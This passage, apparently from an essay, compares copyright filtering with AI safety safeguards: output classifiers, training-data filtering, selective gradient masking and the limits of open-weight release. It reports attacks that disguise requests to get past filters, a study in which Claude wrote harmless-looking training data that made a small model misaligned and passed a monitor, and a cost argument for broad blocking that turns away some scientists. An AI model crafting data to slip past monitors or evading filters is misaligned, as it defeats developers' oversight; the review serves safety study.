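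The refusal rate is just as impressive. Justified and wrongful refusals together made up 0.05% of traffic, so wrongful ones can't exceed that share. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, this would mean at most 5,000 wrongful refusals a day, compared with 99,500 for the hypothetical filter with a 1% false-alarm rate.

An image service probably couldn't match these figures for licensed content. Hardly anyone who uses Claude for ordinary work asks about anything close to nerve agents, so the filter can flag a wide range of related requests without affecting many people. An equally broad filter on an image service would affect many more, because capes, masks and blue aliens are common requests. Anthropic also had to describe only a few subjects, while an image service would have to describe every owner's characters.

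Theoretical work suggests that no filter can be perfect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) argues that a filter cannot reliably judge the meaning of every output if the model follows instructions well enough to encode forbidden content so that only the user can decode it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that some models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard and that the filter has less computing power than the model.

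A filter can be useful without being perfect, and neither result measures how much effort it takes to get past a particular one. Disguise can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older filters to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A filter reduces the danger if getting past it makes the answers less reliable, although someone may find a disguise that harms the answers less.

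### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, much as Adobe and Getty tried to leave out unlicensed pictures. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics.
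2. Software searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. The researchers removed the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. In one version, a small classifier rescued harmless documents for the final phase of training.
4. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtering.

The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. On a test of knowledge related to biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer separately. Their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

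This result seems to be the opposite of the one in *Opt-In Art*, where a model trained on almost no art learned a painter's style from a handful of pictures. This is probably because a style is a small change to skills the model already has, while virology consists of thousands of separate facts that a model can't infer from general text. The measurements also differ, since O'Brien and colleagues used harmless test questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and did not test whether anyone could do harm with the models.

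The filtered models could still use information they were given. They did well on 1,000 questions the researchers wrote, each supplied with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Similarly, a model that has never seen a novel can continue it from three pasted chapters. Circuit breaking made models fail even when they were given the answer, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

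O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful when a company runs the model itself. The company could keep dual-use research in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. SILO, the language model with a removable store of restricted texts, works the same way.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, got a much smaller effect from filtering. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the model's parameters. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model therefore failed twice as often as the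 uncut version but kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3.

Part of the reason may be that Moonshot started the cuts late. The announcement from Kimi, the company's AI service, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Another likely reason is that Moonshot was training the model to be very good at programming, and most of the knowledge needed to hack a program is also needed to repair it.

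Filtering therefore seems to work when a model cannot rebuild the missing material from the rest of its training data. This varies within copyright, as it does within safety. The exact text of an unpublished novel is like virology, because nothing else in the training data supplies it. Batman is more like hacking, because a model that can draw capes, masks and bats already has the parts needed to draw him.

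### Training data that passes the screen

Filtering also relies on a screen that can recognise harmful material. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, making it behave in ways its developers did not want. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts.

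The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment shows that harmless-looking data can teach unwanted behaviour, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. The closest parallel in licensing is the disputed claim that Suno trained v6 on songs generated by its older models. A search for Universal's recordings might not flag those songs.

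One way to depend less on the screen is to let the model learn the unwanted subject, but in a part of the network that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method called selective gradient masking:

1. The developer divides the parameters into a large part to keep and a small part to remove.
2. When the model trains on a text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, only the removable part changes.
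3. After training, the developer deletes the removable part.

The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and used masking to remove biology. They compared masking with a filter that left out only biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the same loss of biology knowledge, masking damaged the model's other knowledge less than either filter did.

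Masking also worked better when labels were wrong. Once the removable part had started to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology articles mostly changed that part too. This could help with licensing, because a fan's drawing of Batman may have no label. But the developer would still need enough correctly labelled pictures of each character to start the process. FlexOlmo's removable experts have a related purpose but separate data by owner instead of by subject, so a mislabelled file stays wherever its owner trained on it. Masking has not yet been shown to separate one superhero from another in an image model, which is a much finer distinction than the one between biology and history.

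### Arguing from copyright to safety

Licensed content is harder to contain than weapons knowledge in several respects, so even if developers can't keep Batman out of a model, they may still be able to keep weapons knowledge out.

A few specialists can largely agree on what counts as serious help with a nerve agent, whereas courts have not settled whether copyright protects a fictional city. There are also millions of copyright owners, and they publish new work every day. A small leak matters more under a licence, because two seconds of a recognisable Batman can break it, while weapons instructions with half the steps missing are much less useful than complete ones. Cunningham and colleagues accounted for this in their test by counting only answers with at least half the usual detail.

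The opposite argument, that a filter good enough for a film studio is good enough for weapons, fails because of what a mistake costs. Suppose a filter estimates a probability *p* that an output is forbidden. Releasing a forbidden output costs *M*, and blocking a permitted one costs *F*. The service should block the output if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

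If a wrongful refusal costs $1 and an unlicensed picture costs $99, the service should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlicensed. If a dangerous answer could cause $1 billion of harm, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. No classifier can estimate such a small probability, so a developer has to block a broad area around the dangerous subject, even though this will annoy some scientists.

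The calculation also assumes that money can measure the harm. That is roughly true of copyright, because a studio can claim damages for an unlicensed clip, have it taken down or agree on a price for it afterwards. The 2,500 forbidden images that the hypothetical filter missed each day might therefore be a business expense, but nobody could compensate the victims of an epidemic in the same way.

Licensed content is also easier to restrict because owners look for violations and report them. A studio that finds Batman on a service can send reference pictures, and the service can improve its filter the same week. A person who obtains dangerous instructions has good reason to keep quiet, so the developer may not learn that its filter failed until somebody uses the instructions.

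### When anyone can download the model

A filter works only while the developer runs the model. Once a company publishes the parameters, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the filter, the account checks or the logs. The company can't recall the copies. Constitutional Classifiers have succeeded with Claude, but a user could switch them off in a downloaded model.

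Once a model is published, only protections inside its parameters remain, and some last longer than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking soon stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a user could undo it by accident. Models trained on filtered data did not gain knowledge of biological threats from the same articles. For a developer that plans to publish a model, filtering the training data may therefore be more useful than improving a classifier.

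This helps less with licences, because users can still add a painter's style with an adapter. Removable parts are also much less useful. If a record label withdraws its expert from a model like FlexOlmo, the developer can delete it from its own copy, but anyone who has downloaded the full model still has it. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave the label's expert out of the public version from the start.

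Publishing a model makes it easier to check. Anyone, including a copyright owner, can test an open model for memorised text without asking the developer, as Cooper and colleagues did with *Harry Potter*. By then, however, it is too late to withdraw the model.
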